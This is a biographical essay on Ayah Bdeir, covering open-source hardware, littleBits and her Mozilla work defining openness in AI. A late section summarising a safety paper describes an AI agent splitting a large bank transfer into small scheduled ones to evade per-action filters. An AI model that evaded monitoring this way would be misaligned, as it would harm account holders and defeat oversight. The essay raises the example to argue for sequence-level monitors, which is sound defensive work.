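# Ayah Bdeir: from the MIT Media Lab and littleBits to Mozilla and Current AI

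## Engineering, art and open-source hardware, to 2011

Ayah Bdeir (born 1982) is an engineer and entrepreneur who grew up in Beirut and has worked mostly in New York. In 2011 she founded littleBits, which made electronics kits whose parts snap together with magnets, and she sold the company in 2019. From 2023 she advised Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, on AI. Since January 2026 she has been chief executive of Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and private funders that funds and builds AI meant to serve the public. Before littleBits she was an artist. Between 2008 and 2011 she held fellowships at Eyebeam, an art and technology centre in New York, and at Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes free licences for sharing creative work. She took up open source in those years, and in a 2026 podcast interview that Graham transcribed in *Open Source Is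 Mischief*, she described her career since then as an effort to carry it into other fields.

To open-source something is to publish it under a licence that lets anyone study, use, change and share it. For software, developers publish the source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler turns into a running program. For a circuit board, they publish the design files (the wiring diagram, board layout and parts list). IEEE's *Open source hardware* draws this comparison but calls it imperfect, because nobody can copy a board without materials, machines and suppliers. An AI model has at least three parts that a developer can publish or keep back. The model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output, and anyone who has them can run and adapt the model. The code shows how the developer trained the model and how to run it. The training data shows what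 the model learned from, and without it an outsider cannot repeat the training or check the material for gaps and bias. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and training data.

### Training and *Random Search*

Bdeir graduated from the American University of Beirut in 2004 with degrees in computer engineering and sociology, then completed a master's at the MIT Media Lab in 2006. There she joined the Computing Culture research group, led by the artist and engineer Chris Csikszentmihalyi. *computing culture group* (Johnson, 2003), a newspaper portrait, described a basement full of Lego-like blocks, couches and wandering dogs, which one visitor had called "Montessori for adults". In *ayah bdeir*, a self-introduction from her first year, Bdeir placed her own projects between technology and social activism. One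 was a web server that collected spam and displayed it in public places as evidence of what a culture wants and worries about, and another became her thesis.

In *&lt;random&gt; search*, Bdeir (2006) responded to airport pat-downs with an undergarment that recorded them. Security inspectors after September 2001 had wide latitude to pick passengers for extra screening, and members of minorities accused them of profiling, both in the supposedly random selection and in the search itself. Few filed complaints, and those who did had only their own account to offer, which officials might not take seriously. Bdeir spread pressure sensors across the garment and designed them to escape detection at the checkpoint. They were made of quantum tunnelling composites, materials that conduct electricity better the harder they are pressed. During a search, the garment logged the pressure on the wearer's body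 in standard units, so that people could compare searches. The wearer could then analyse the log, share it, perform with it, use it to accuse somebody or simply keep it.

*Underwear for airport searches*, a post on the blog We Make Money Not Art, describes a more theatrical version of the suit, made of thin, stretchy cotton. Trails of small lights traced the path of the inspector's hands across the traveller's body, either during the pat-down or in later playback.

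Bdeir thought the digital record legible and repeatable enough to serve as evidence against security officials. This seems the weakest part of the scheme, because a pressure log shows where and how hard an officer pressed but not whether the officer had a reason to. Bdeir also wrote that official standards for what counts as a breach were lax or missing, though the piece doesn't need such a standard to work as a performance. She still had the same underlying concern in the 2026 interview, where she asked how anyone is to examine the mistakes of AI systems in police and immigration departments if those systems are closed.

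After MIT she worked for a while as a financial consultant. In 2008 she won the fellowship at Eyebeam and built the first littleBits prototype there. Eyebeam's *Open Studios* (2009), a programme for visitors, lists her among that year's senior fellows and describes her as an artist who put technology where it does not usually belong, "from kitschy underwear, to design furniture".

### Why a circuit board is harder to open than a program

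littleBits turned an interest into a practical problem. Bdeir wanted to publish her circuit designs and also to build a company on them, and the licences that programmers relied on did not fit.

Those licences rest on copyright, which covers a program from the moment somebody writes it, so the owner can attach conditions to every copy. Hardware licences have a much weaker legal basis. *The CERN Open Hardware Licence*, a 2012 article by Ayass and Serrano, a lawyer and an engineer at the European particle physics laboratory, explains why. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and it is debatable whether it covers design drawings of this sort or extends to objects made from them. The article cites a provision of British law under which making an article from a design document does not infringe the copyright in that document. A manufacturer in such a country might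 build the board from the published drawings without owing the designer anything.

Patents cover how a device works, but an inventor has to apply and pay for them. A hobbyist without a patent has no patent rights to share, and cannot be sure that nobody else holds a patent on the design. The licence that Ayass and Serrano wrote for CERN therefore lets others use the designer's own patents where the design needs them, but gives no warranty about anyone else's.

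Copying a program costs almost nothing, but making a circuit board requires parts that people can buy and a factory willing to assemble them. The Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA), a non-profit that has looked after the field's shared standards since 2012, describes an extreme case in its history of the field. It says a volunteer project to design a free 3D graphics chip found that the first production run would cost about $2 million, and its founder had to start a company to attempt it.

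### The workshop and the Definition

In early 2010 Bdeir took her questions to John Wilbanks, a vice-president at Creative Commons who was advising her. The two decided to put them to other people in the same position, and held a workshop at Eyebeam on 17 March. Several of the right people were already in New York for a meeting of the team behind Arduino, the hobbyist circuit board. Founders and staff of Adafruit and SparkFun (sellers of electronics to hobbyists), MakerBot (3D printers) and Bug Labs (modular gadgets) also came.

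The stated purpose, according to Eyebeam's announcement, *Opening Hardware*, was to help form better licensing options. But Wilbanks and Thinh Nguyen, the general counsel of Creative Commons, advised the group to leave the law alone for the time being, since legal work would probably be long and painful, and to agree first on what good practice was. David Mellis, one of Arduino's founders, gave the reasoning in an email circulated the following month, *open-source hardware definition* (Mellis 2010). He observed that "open source" has a fairly clear meaning in software although no trademark protects it. A definition of open-source hardware that practitioners accepted might likewise set norms for anyone who used the term.

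Bdeir, Mellis and Windell Oskay, of the kit maker Evil Mad Scientist Laboratories, organised the discussion that produced the first draft of the Open Source Hardware Definition. Version 0.3 went out for public comment on 13 July 2010 with sixteen names under it. *Open source hardware* (2010), the announcement in the hobbyist magazine *Make*, introduced Bdeir as the effort's coordinator. In it, she wrote that Creative Commons had recently appointed her a fellow, though according to OSHWA she was already a fellow at the start of the year. Version 1.0 followed on 10 February 2011.

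The Open Source Hardware Definition is not itself a licence. It is a list of twelve criteria for judging licences, and its drafters adapted it from the Open Source Definition for software, which Bruce Perens and the developers of the Debian operating system had written. The text in OSHWA's *Definition* comes down to these demands:

- The designer must publish the design files in the format that an engineer would want for making changes, such as the native file of a drafting program. Printer-ready artwork does not count, and neither do files that someone has deliberately obscured.
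- The documentation must state which portion of the design is open, if not all of it.
- The licence must let anyone modify the design, and manufacture and sell products made from it, without paying a royalty. It may require credit to the original designer, and it may require that changed versions carry another name or be released on the same terms.
- The licence may not exclude any person, group or field of use. The text names business and nuclear research as uses that a designer cannot forbid.

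The remaining criteria bar a licence from tying the design to one product or technology, or from restricting other goods sold with it.

Version 0.3 required the designer of a device that needs software to work either to release that software as open source or to document the device well enough for others to write their own. Version 1.0 says only that the licence "may require" this, so a board can apparently qualify even if its software stays closed. The accompanying statement of principles says that open hardware "ideally" uses readily available components and standard processes, but none of the twelve criteria requires them.

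### The Summit, the logo and a split

The Open Hardware Summit, the field's annual conference, began separately. Peter Semmelhack, the founder of Bug Labs, asked his head of research, Alicia Gibb, whether people would come to a meeting about manufacturing open hardware and making a business of it. He had about twenty people in mind, but she told him she could get three hundred. Semmelhack suggested the name in January 2010, and Gibb was already planning the event when Bdeir joined her in June and added the legal side. About 320 people came to New York on 23 September, as many as the venue could hold. Gibb and Bdeir also chaired the second Summit, in 2011, which had 350 attendees and 22 speakers. Others then took over.

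The open-source hardware logo began in December 2010, when Nathan Seidle of SparkFun asked for a mark to print on the open products he sold and offered one that his own designer had drawn. Bdeir preferred the Summit's logo, and a third participant proposed the mark of OHANDA, an earlier alliance for open hardware design. After a long argument, the group agreed to hold a public competition, which drew 129 entries. A committee that Bdeir had invited scored them and put the top ten to an online vote. "Golden Orb", a gear-shaped design by Macklin Chaffee, won in April 2011. OSHWA's *OSHW Logo Selected!* (2011) gave the turnout as almost 9,000. Hackaday's *oshw logo announced* (2011) reported more than 3,100 duplicate votes from a few users, which the organisers said they had removed before naming the winner.

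Perens, whose software definition had been the model, sat on that committee but broke with the group later the same year, a few days after the second Summit. He objected that nobody could trademark the chosen logo and that the new hardware licences would not hold up in court. Phillip Torrone of Adafruit, who gave most of the replies, argued that the public had voted for the logo and that the informal system had worked so far. He added that most makers of open hardware could not afford a lawsuit even with an enforceable licence. Torrone had a point about money, but a norm without legal force binds only people who care about their reputation with the others. Perens's worry about the logo was also partly borne out when the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, later complained that the gear logo infringed its own. OSHWA had to negotiate an agreement to keep using it.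 Perens continued under the name "open hardware", which he had trademarked years before, while the rest kept "open source hardware".

### Two claims on her website

In the *Biography* on her website, Ayah Bdeir calls herself a co-founder of the open hardware movement and one of the authors of the original Open Source Hardware Definition. She says the definition led to the association and to the CERN Open Hardware Licence, "now used on millions of products worldwide".

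The open-source hardware movement predates Bdeir's involvement. OSHWA's history of the movement begins in 1997, when Perens launched a programme that let manufacturers certify that they had documented how to write software for their devices. Several projects followed in 1998 and 1999, but most faded within a year or two. Arduino, Adafruit and SparkFun revived the field in the mid-2000s, a group of amateur radio operators published the first open hardware licence in 2007, and OHANDA began in 2009. Bdeir's contribution in 2010 was to bring the scattered practitioners into one room and keep them talking until they had a common text.

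Many people contributed to the text of the Definition. OSHWA singles out Mellis and Oskay for significant contributions, and SparkFun's *Open Source Hardware* names Mellis, Oskay and Torrone as the people working it out. Freedom Defined, the wiki that hosted the drafts, credits "a large number of people" on two mailing lists. Bdeir's own description from the time fits these accounts better than her biography does. In *OSHW Logo Selection*, she called Oskay one of the Definition's most active writers and herself a "co organizer" of it. Gibb led the founding of OSHWA in 2012, with a board that did not include Bdeir. It was founded partly to give the Summit and the Definition a home, so the 2010 work did lead to it.

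The connection to CERN is much weaker. Javier Serrano, an engineer there, began work on a public repository for hardware designs in 2008, and it went online in January 2009, more than a year before the Eyebeam workshop. In the laboratory's press release, *CERN launches Open Hardware initiative* (2011), he said he was motivated by "well-intentioned envy" of colleagues who wrote software for Linux and had a large community to share it with. The repository needed rules for sharing, so Serrano went to CERN's knowledge transfer group, where Myriam Ayass drafted the licence. Their 2012 article says they did not adopt an existing licence because CERN wanted to trace where its designs went and, as an intergovernmental body, needed special terms for settling disputes. The article does not mention the Definition among these reasons.

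CERN published version 1.0 of its licence in March 2011, a month after the Definition, and according to OSHWA the drafters aimed from the start to comply with it. CERN offers the licence to any designer who wants one that meets the Definition's criteria. The Definition gave CERN's lawyer a standard to work towards and probably made the licence more useful to outsiders, but the project had its own origin and would very likely have gone ahead without the Definition.

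The figure of millions of products is hard to check because the original licence only invited manufacturers to report how many they had made. CERN considered making these reports compulsory but dropped the idea, partly to avoid scaring companies away. In 2012 Ayass and Serrano counted 19 projects under the licence in CERN's repository. Its use has surely grown since, and CERN released a broader second version nine years after the first.

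## littleBits: the product, the company and its sale, 2008 to 2019

While Bdeir was helping to define open-source hardware, she was turning her Eyebeam prototype into a product she could sell. She explained the idea in a 2009 paper, *Electronics as material: littleBits*. Designers try out shapes in cardboard or clay on the first day of a project, but they usually add circuits much later, because building them takes training. Bdeir wanted to move electronics "from late stages of the design process to its earliest ones" (quoted in Faris, Blick, Labriola and colleagues, *Situating Our Project*). The Industrial Designers Society of America (IDSA), which gave littleBits a gold award in 2013, noted that hardly anyone takes lessons in Styrofoam or clay, yet people build models with them from elementary school onwards.

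Bdeir gave a fuller argument in her 2014 keynote, *The Internet as material*. Hardware came either as loose components on a breadboard (a plastic board for testing circuits), which beginners could not use, or as finished gadgets, which their owners could not change. Software had a layer of ready-made parts in between. Programmers can combine these parts and ignore what is inside them, so few write the low-level instructions that a processor runs. She wanted the same for circuits, but she couldn't find a modular one to buy in early 2008.

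She also argued that companies only make what enough people will buy, which leaves out needs that only one person has. One of her employees had built a device that showed whether the office bathroom was free, so that he didn't have to walk over and check. She called this a product with "an audience of one".

### How the modules work

Each module is a small circuit board with one function, such as a button, a buzzer or a light. Magnets at the edges hold the boards together and are oriented so that nobody can join them the wrong way round. Spinrad's *littleBits Starter Kit* describes three spring-loaded contacts in each joint, for supply voltage, signal and ground. The connector's colour shows the module's role: blue for power, pink for input, green for output and orange for wiring. According to The Verge's *LittleBits' electric LEGOs get supercharged with new cash*, Bdeir chose these four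 groups over an engineer's categories, such as resistors and transistors, because she thought beginners would find them easier.

Suppose someone snaps together a blue power module, a pink sound sensor and a green light, in that order. The power module feeds the supply and ground lines, which run through the whole chain and power every module. The sensor controls the signal line, passing on little or no signal while the room is quiet, so the light stays dark. A clap makes the sensor raise the signal, and the light comes on. The user can swap the light for a motor without changing anything else, because the motor responds to the same line. If the sensor is placed after the light, clapping no longer affects the light, because each module responds only to what comes before it.

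Jordi Borras, the company's lead designer, used this arrangement in a carousel that Innovation Toronto described. It combined paper horses with three lights, a motor and a sound sensor, and a clap started it. Other modules handled simple logic, such as an AND gate, which passes on a signal only when both inputs are on. A builder could use it to require a clap and a pressed button together.

This design conflicts somewhat with one of Bdeir's reasons for it. She complained in the keynote that people no longer understood the technology around them, but the modules were designed to hide their circuits. She said that users of a module that displays numbers just want to see a number and don't care how the circuit is made. A child who builds the clap light learns what a sensor does and how one part controls another, but would need the design files to learn how the sensor turns sound into a voltage.

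### From designers' tool to children's kit

Bdeir made the first version of littleBits while working with Jeff Hoefs at the design firm Smart Design. It was a small experiment to get designers to invent with electronics, and she did not intend it as a product. The early boards were made of cardboard and copper tape, and she later joked that they worked only if "you did not breathe on them".

In 2009 Bdeir and Jie Qi, then her intern at Eyebeam, took handmade modules to Maker Faire, a festival for amateur inventors. In *LittleBits Goes Big*, Bdeir (2019) recalled that the modules kept failing and that the two of them felt like frauds. Children queued at the booth anyway. Visitors could propose new modules on a wall, and their requests included a light sensor, a buzzer and a "penguin finder". Bdeir has given different but compatible accounts of what persuaded her to start selling the modules.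 At a 2018 event, she credited parents at the fair (element14, 2018). In the podcast interview that Graham transcribed, she said it was people who wrote asking to buy the modules after she put them online.

The prototype did not become a product until 2011. The magnetic connector alone took two and a half years. A factory in China made the connector, and SparkFun made the first modules. littleBits launched as a company in September 2011 and made its first sales at Maker Faire in New York. Its only staff were Bdeir and Paul Rothman, a creative technologist. Bdeir has said that a hardware founder can't start with a rough version and a couple of people in a garage, as a software founder can, because the first paying customer already expects quality control, shipping and returns.

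Bdeir told the keynote audience that the littleBits modules were "not toys", and *Make* (2014) reported that the child-friendly image of the early marketing had never been her long-term plan.

### The money and the changes of direction

littleBits announced four rounds of investment:

| Date | Amount | Led by | Plans at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $850,000 | Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab was an early investor | Starting the company |
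| July 2012 | $3.65 million | True Ventures | More engineers, 30 new modules, better manufacturing |
| November 2013 | $11.1 million | True Ventures and Foundry Group | A platform for inventing with hardware and software |
| June 2015 | $44.2 million | DFJ Growth | Schools, sales abroad, corporate customers |

VentureBeat reported that True Ventures led the 2012 round, the first with institutional money. The company named the leaders of the later rounds in its own announcements (littleBits, 2013, and littleBits, for the 2015 round). The four rounds total $59.8 million, close to the $59 million that Global Venturing reported after the last one.

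Later sources give higher totals for the money littleBits raised. *LittleBits CEO talks new Disney partnership* (Roberts, 2019) gives "more than $60 million", and the host of the 2026 podcast used about the same figure. Bdeir's biography on Eyebeam's site gives over $70 million, and *Sphero, littleBits, DIY, JAM* (Adafruit, 2019) quotes a total of $70.1 million from the investment database Crunchbase. The company may have raised about $10 million more after 2015 without much publicity, in which case "more than $60 million" is correct but low.

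The 2015 funding was meant to expand littleBits beyond toys. Higginbotham (2015), in *LittleBits grabs $44.2 million funding for prototyping push*, described a plan to make the modules an essential tool for companies testing ideas. The software firm SAP was already using them to prototype a smart wallet. Jenny Lawton, a former chief executive of MakerBot, joined as chief strategy officer. Higginbotham wrote that most investors in connected toys had done badly, but thought the corporate business might help littleBits do better.

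Its best-known success after that was the Droid Inventor Kit, which let children build and modify their own Star Wars robot. littleBits released it in 2017, a year after joining Disney's programme for young companies. By Bdeir's account it was the best-selling Star Wars toy of late 2017, and it won the Toy Association's award for creative toy of the year. In August 2018 the company bought DIY.org, an online community where children share projects. *LittleBits*, an essay on a Harvard student platform, interprets the purchase as a move from a library of projects towards an education platform. By spring 2019, School Library Journal was reporting a renewed focus on education, with $149 packs of extra classroom material.

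Within about four years, littleBits shifted its emphasis from corporate prototyping to licensed toys and then to schools. These markets overlapped, and a company with one set of modules could reasonably try several. But the changes probably also reflect how hard the business was. Bdeir wrote of "multiple near-death experiences", including manufacturing failures that sent staff on overnight flights to China and sudden closures of big retailers that left littleBits products on clearance.

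### Reach, and the evidence on learning

In 2015 the company counted 2,100 schools and universities among its users. Ayah Bdeir's website now gives figures of 20,000 schools and more than $150 million in lifetime revenue. Both website figures are Bdeir's own, and littleBits was a private company. The revenue figure is at least compatible with the statement at the time of the sale that littleBits and its buyer had together sold more than $500 million of products. The school figure is harder to interpret, because a school with one unused kit counts the same as a school that uses the modules every week.

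Bdeir also put the share of girls among users at 35 to 40 per cent, which she called four times the industry average. She had designed for this from the start. In an interview with Fortune (2014), she said the circuit boards were white because the usual green looked too much like electronics and put people off. In April 2019, littleBits and Disney announced Snap the Gap, a $4 million pilot programme to keep girls interested in technology at around the age of ten, when Bdeir thought many were about to lose interest. Each girl was to have a mentor who worked in science or engineering.

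No independent study seems to have measured what pupils learned from littleBits. Bdeir pointed to decades of research on learning through play, and to teachers who told her that struggling pupils often became the most engaged. When Sphero, a maker of programmable robots, bought the company, it cited research in which pupils who had weekly hands-on activities did 40 to 70 per cent better in science, mathematics and other subjects. That research concerned hands-on learning in general, and it doesn't establish that the activities caused the difference, since schools that can afford them every week may have other advantages.

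Faris and colleagues give an outside account of littleBits, though their study involved adults. In a 2016 graduate course at Texas Tech University, five doctoral students experimented with the kits, wrote instructions for other users and had to build a machine designed to fail. Faris and colleagues found the modules useful for teaching rhetoric and composition, but advised readers to be critical of the company's "utopian rhetoric of empowerment". They did not test whether the students learned more than they would have with other materials.

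### How open it was

At the time of the 2012 funding round, The Verge described Bdeir as firmly committed to keeping littleBits open source, and anyone could download the design files from the company's website. Two years later, *Make* reported that the circuits had an open licence and their schematics were on the code-sharing site GitHub, but that the company held a patent on the magnetic connectors. Bdeir welcomed people to use the schematics to make their own pieces. *Make* did not report how she justified keeping the connector closed.

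A likely commercial reason is that the connector had taken her years of work and made every module fit all the others. A rival could copy the sound sensor from the published files, but could not sell a version with the patented connector without littleBits' permission. In September 2014 the company did open a marketplace, bitLab, where outsiders could submit their own modules, on terms littleBits set, in return for a 10 per cent cut.

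The Open Source Hardware Definition allows a designer to open only part of a product if the documentation specifies which part, so Bdeir could fairly call the circuits open. But this was a weaker kind of openness than the word suggests, because most of the appeal of littleBits lay in how the modules fitted together, which the patent covered.

littleBits's open-source releases also failed to keep up with its products, and "open source" is a fair description of the early circuits but fits the company of 2019 much less well. When the company was sold that year, it had more than 70 modules. Adafruit noted at the time that only some of them were on GitHub, under version 1.2 of the CERN licence, and that these dated from five to eight years earlier. Bdeir's website says she holds over a dozen patents.

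### The sale to Sphero

Sphero, based in Boulder, Colorado, announced its purchase of littleBits on 23 August 2019. Wan (2019), in *Sphero Makes a Big Acquisition in littleBits*, linked the deal to Sphero's own change of direction. The company had laid off 45 employees in early 2018, explaining that it was returning to education after a period in consumer toys. Sphero's chief executive, Paul Berberian, said the two companies shared a mission to make hands-on learning fun and could now offer everything from programming a robot to building a synthesizer. The deal gave Sphero a combined portfolio of more than 140 patents, according to GamesBeat's *Sphero acquires modular electronics company LittleBits*.

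Neither company disclosed the price, so outsiders can't tell whether the investors got their money back. A spokesperson also declined to tell Kidscreen whether there would be layoffs (*Sphero buys littleBits*, 2019). Berberian ran the merged company, and Bdeir left immediately. In her farewell post, quoted in Startup MGZN's *Female-led EdTech startup LittleBits gets acquired by Sphero*, she wrote that littleBits would have a home with a company that shared its mission.

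The cloudBit, released in July 2014, connected a chain of modules to the internet over wi-fi, so that a text message could set off a pet feeder, for example. Bdeir had presented it as an alternative to connected devices whose uses Google or Apple decided in advance. But it relied on servers that the company ran, and Sphero, the new owner, later shut them down and ended support. The web links printed in the original kits also stopped working. Ordinary modules still snap together without a server, but cloudBit owners depended on the company's decision to keep its servers running, and a published circuit diagram could not have kept them online.

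### Honours, and public work after the sale

The Museum of Modern Art in New York showed littleBits in its 2011 exhibition *Talk to Me* and added the modules to its permanent collection that October. MoMA's *Ayah Bdeir. littleBits* describes them as a way for nonexperts to assemble circuit prototypes intuitively. TED made Bdeir a Fellow in 2012, and she presented the modules on its stage that year. *MIT Technology Review* named her among its 35 Innovators Under 35 in 2014 for littleBits. The BBC included her in its 100 Women list in 2019 for her broader influence.

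The best evidence of the original idea's influence is the Lasting Impact Award that the 2009 paper received in 2025, when the company was no longer Bdeir's. The award came from the conference on Tangible, Embedded and Embodied Interaction (TEI), run by the computing society ACM. According to MIT Media Lab's *Ayah Bdeir receives The Lasting Impact Award from TEI Conference 2025*, it recognised the paper's influence on research into how people interact with computers, and on designers and technologists who came to treat hardware as a creative medium.

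After the sale, Bdeir turned for a time to politics in Lebanon, where mass protests began in October 2019. She co-founded Daleel Thawra (roughly, "guide to the revolution"), an online directory of protests, volunteer initiatives and places to donate. She also stayed connected to the Media Lab's start-ups. The Lab's news items about her include a summit held by E14, a venture fund for companies that come out of the Lab, but do not specify her role there.

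## Mozilla, 2023 to 2025: defining openness in AI and relating it to safety

Bdeir returned to open source in 2023, this time in AI, as an adviser to Mozilla. Mozilla includes a non-profit foundation, the corporation that makes Firefox, an investment fund called Mozilla Ventures and an AI company called Mozilla.ai. The foundation lists her as a senior adviser, while according to her website she "leads Mozilla's AI strategy" and works across all four bodies. These descriptions can both be accurate if "senior adviser" is her title and leading the strategy is her job. Mozilla published its AI strategy in an essay under her name, but her title suggests that other people ran the organisations that had to carry it out.

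In her essay *Shaping AI we can trust*, Bdeir set three aims: web products that people enjoy and that make money, open-source building blocks good enough to compete, and a public-interest counterweight to commercial AI. She grouped existing Mozilla projects under them, such as Common Voice, an open collection of recorded speech for training voice software. The third aim included early policy work on "public AI", an alternative that non-profit and government labs would build with open-source communities. She later pursued that idea at Current AI.

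Mozilla also credits her on *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, published on 22 February 2024. The report updated a 2020 Mozilla paper and proposed next steps on openness, competition and accountability. Most of her published work at Mozilla concerned openness, beginning with what a developer has to publish to fairly call something "open", a question she had faced with circuit boards in 2010.

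### Openness as a matter of degree

In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people from AI companies, non-profit labs and civil society for the first Columbia Convening. Bdeir was one of two contact authors for the paper that followed. Her co-authors included Yann LeCun of Meta and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that maintains the definition of open-source software.

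The Open Source Hardware Definition requires the files an engineer would want for making changes. Those files are clear for a circuit board, but *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that they are unclear for a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses). Someone can change the model's writing style by adjusting its weights, but removing what it learned from a fraudulent document may require taking the document out of the training data and training the model again.

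The group split the AI stack, the layers an AI product depends on, into parts and described what outsiders can do with each. It did not decide which parts a developer must publish.

| Part | What a developer can publish | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The text used for training, the examples used for fine-tuning, human ratings of answers, test sets | Studying bias and toxic material, seeing how the developer shaped the model's behaviour, fixing gaps in the tests |
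| Code | Programs for cleaning data, training, fine-tuning and running the model | Judging data quality, retraining on other data, cheaper adaptation and use |
| Weights | The final weights, snapshots from during training, compressed versions | Running and adapting the model, studying its internals, tracing how it learns |
| Documentation | Sources of the data, computing power used, test results | Comparing models, estimating their carbon footprint, knowing their weak points |
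| Safeguards | Content filters, safety instructions, usage rules | Testing the filters for holes and reusing them |
| Licence | Terms for the data, code and weights | Knowing what the law allows |

Suppose a company releases a chatbot's weights but keeps the training data private. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building, but it cannot check whether the model was trained on outdated medical advice.

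Basdevant and colleagues also distinguished the model from the system around it, which includes the chips it runs on, the interface and the filters. They argued that safety depends on the whole system, because a model alone lacks the context needed to detect misuse. They listed fifteen possible benefits of openness, from reproducible research to cheaper public procurement, and pointed out that if openness failed to deliver one of them, such as security, the others would remain.

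The framework is good for describing a release, but it sets no minimum. A company could publish whichever part it least minds sharing and call the result open, and critics could use the framework only to say exactly what was missing. The people who wrote it accepted this because they wanted a common vocabulary that others could build rules on. That vocabulary has lasted. The journal *Communications of the ACM* published a version in 2026, and in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Mark Surman, one of its authors, again recommended treating openness as a gradient.

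### The definition of open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wanted a yes-or-no test for open-source AI, like the one it had for software. It began work in 2023 and took drafts to workshops around the world, which Tech Brew's *A new definition of open-source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024) described as a roadshow. Working groups voted on which components of an AI system a developer must release. According to OSI's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a component was required if it received more than twice the average number of votes and excluded if it received less than half the average. The votes measured how many participants wanted a component, which is not quite the same as whether anyone can study or modify the system without it.

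Bdeir took part in the process and told *MIT Technology Review* in August 2024 that participants had agreed fairly easily on requiring the weights, but that training data was more contentious. Slashdot's *We Finally Have an 'Official' Definition For Open Source AI* dates version 1.0 to 28 October 2024.

Under the definition, anyone may use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system. The developer must publish the weights and the code, but may describe the training data in detail instead of releasing it. OSI allowed this because, it said, the law often lets developers train on data they may not pass on, such as medical records, copyrighted works and Indigenous knowledge.

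The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) rejected this in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*. He granted that OSI had a point about medical data but proposed calling such models "open weights" instead. A reader on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, quoted Tom Callaway as calling the exception a loophole that would "devalue the meaning of 'open source' in all other contexts". Companies had the opposite complaint, that the definition was too strict. Meta promoted its Llama models as open source, but they didn't meet the definition because Meta published no information about their training data, as Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* noted.

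Bdeir's author page at Mozilla includes the organisation's endorsement of the draft, *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI*. In it, Mozilla defended the compromise, arguing that a stricter rule would disqualify much otherwise open work. Mozilla conceded that the treatment of data would need refining, and it valued a firm line against "openwashing", the practice of advertising closed or half-open models as open source.

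A narrower exception would probably have been better. The medical example justifies withholding only data that the law forbids a developer to share. The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024) quotes a reading of this kind, in which the data belongs in the release "unless it's illegal to distribute". But the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes the requirement as the training data or a detailed account of it, which sounds as if developers can freely choose either.

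Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, meets the definition's requirement for weights. To count as open source, it would also need published training code, a description of its data detailed enough for others to build a similar system, and terms that permit all four freedoms. OSI gives Olmo, from the non-profit lab Ai2, as an example of a model that qualifies. Researchers inserted new facts into Olmo's training data and found that the model memorised some and forgot others, an experiment that nobody could repeat with weights alone.

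The argument continues. Two years after version 1.0, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future, which it announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

Bdeir also responded to the dispute by helping to increase the supply of data that developers can share. Mozilla worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, on a meeting of experts and a 2025 paper on good practice, which she co-wrote. The two organisations also published toolkits for turning recordings and documents into datasets, and collaborated on a large collection of openly licensed text and a model trained on it. If such collections become good enough, fewer developers will be able to say they had to keep their data private.

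### The second Convening and the missing safety tools

At the end of October 2023, just before the British government's AI safety summit, Mozilla and Columbia coordinated an open letter defending openness in AI. More than 1,800 people signed its claim that for safety "openness is an antidote not a poison". Many people who worried about AI safety instead regarded openness as part of the problem.

The second Columbia Convening, held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, was meant to turn that slogan into a programme. More than 45 people took part, twelve of whom had already spent six weeks on a 40-page background document. The resulting paper had three lead authors, including Bdeir. The other authors came from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and several universities and non-profits, but not from OpenAI or Anthropic.

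François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, set out five directions for research. They asked where in a system's development the affected communities should have a say, and how content filters could cover more than text and adapt to local needs. They wanted a map of the scattered open-source safety tools, safeguards for agents (AI systems that take actions by themselves), and a broader account of harm that would include policing and warfare. They then went through the existing tools risk by risk and found large gaps:

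- For child safety, there was no open benchmark for testing a model. Filters recognised abuse images by matching them against a catalogue of known ones, so they missed new and AI-generated images.
- Filters for violent or hateful content mostly handled English text in chatbots.
- Developers had no benchmark for whether a model leaks personal information.
- Most training methods against jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, were research prototypes and not finished tools.
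- Few tools could monitor a model once people were using it.

The paper's most useful idea, from its section on agents, is that harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence. For example, a banking agent might be allowed to read balances, save payment templates and schedule transfers. A single transfer of $30,000 would set off an alarm, but the agent could schedule three of $9,999 at three in the morning, and a filter that checks each action separately would pass them all. François and colleagues therefore called for classifiers that check the whole sequence, perhaps with a second agent monitoring the first.

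Some of this work continued at ROOST, which develops and distributes open-source safety tools. François and colleagues write that Columbia and Mozilla launched it after the meeting. It debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Bdeir called it one of the summit's most exciting announcements in a post on Mozilla's blog. Small developers stand to gain the most from these tools, because companies that sell access to closed models usually build in some filters, while people who download a model's weights have to find their own.

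However, the paper covers only accidents and deliberate misuse by people with little skill, and leaves highly capable attackers for separate discussion. This omission is crucial because better tools for careful developers don't stop a user who has the weights from removing the safeguards.

### Three premises

In the 2026 interview that Graham transcribed, Bdeir based her general case for openness on three premises: technology governs every part of life and so has to suit everyone, most people will never work for a big Silicon Valley company, and openness is the best way to include them.

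Her own example supports part of this. She once asked an image generator for a picture of an iftar, the evening meal that breaks the Ramadan fast from food and water. It produced small, half-empty plates, orange hummus and no water. She spent about a day trying to work out why, and blamed training images that reflected Western ideas of the Middle East. She would have needed the training data to confirm that, and it is the one part that the OSI definition lets developers withhold.

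But access to a model does not give people a say in its design. Basdevant and colleagues acknowledged that adapting a large model takes expensive chips, so well-funded labs keep much of their influence even when the model files are free. Regulators and public buyers can also act on behalf of people who will never open a model file. The premise is a good argument for giving outsiders influence, but a weaker one for openness as the best way to do it.

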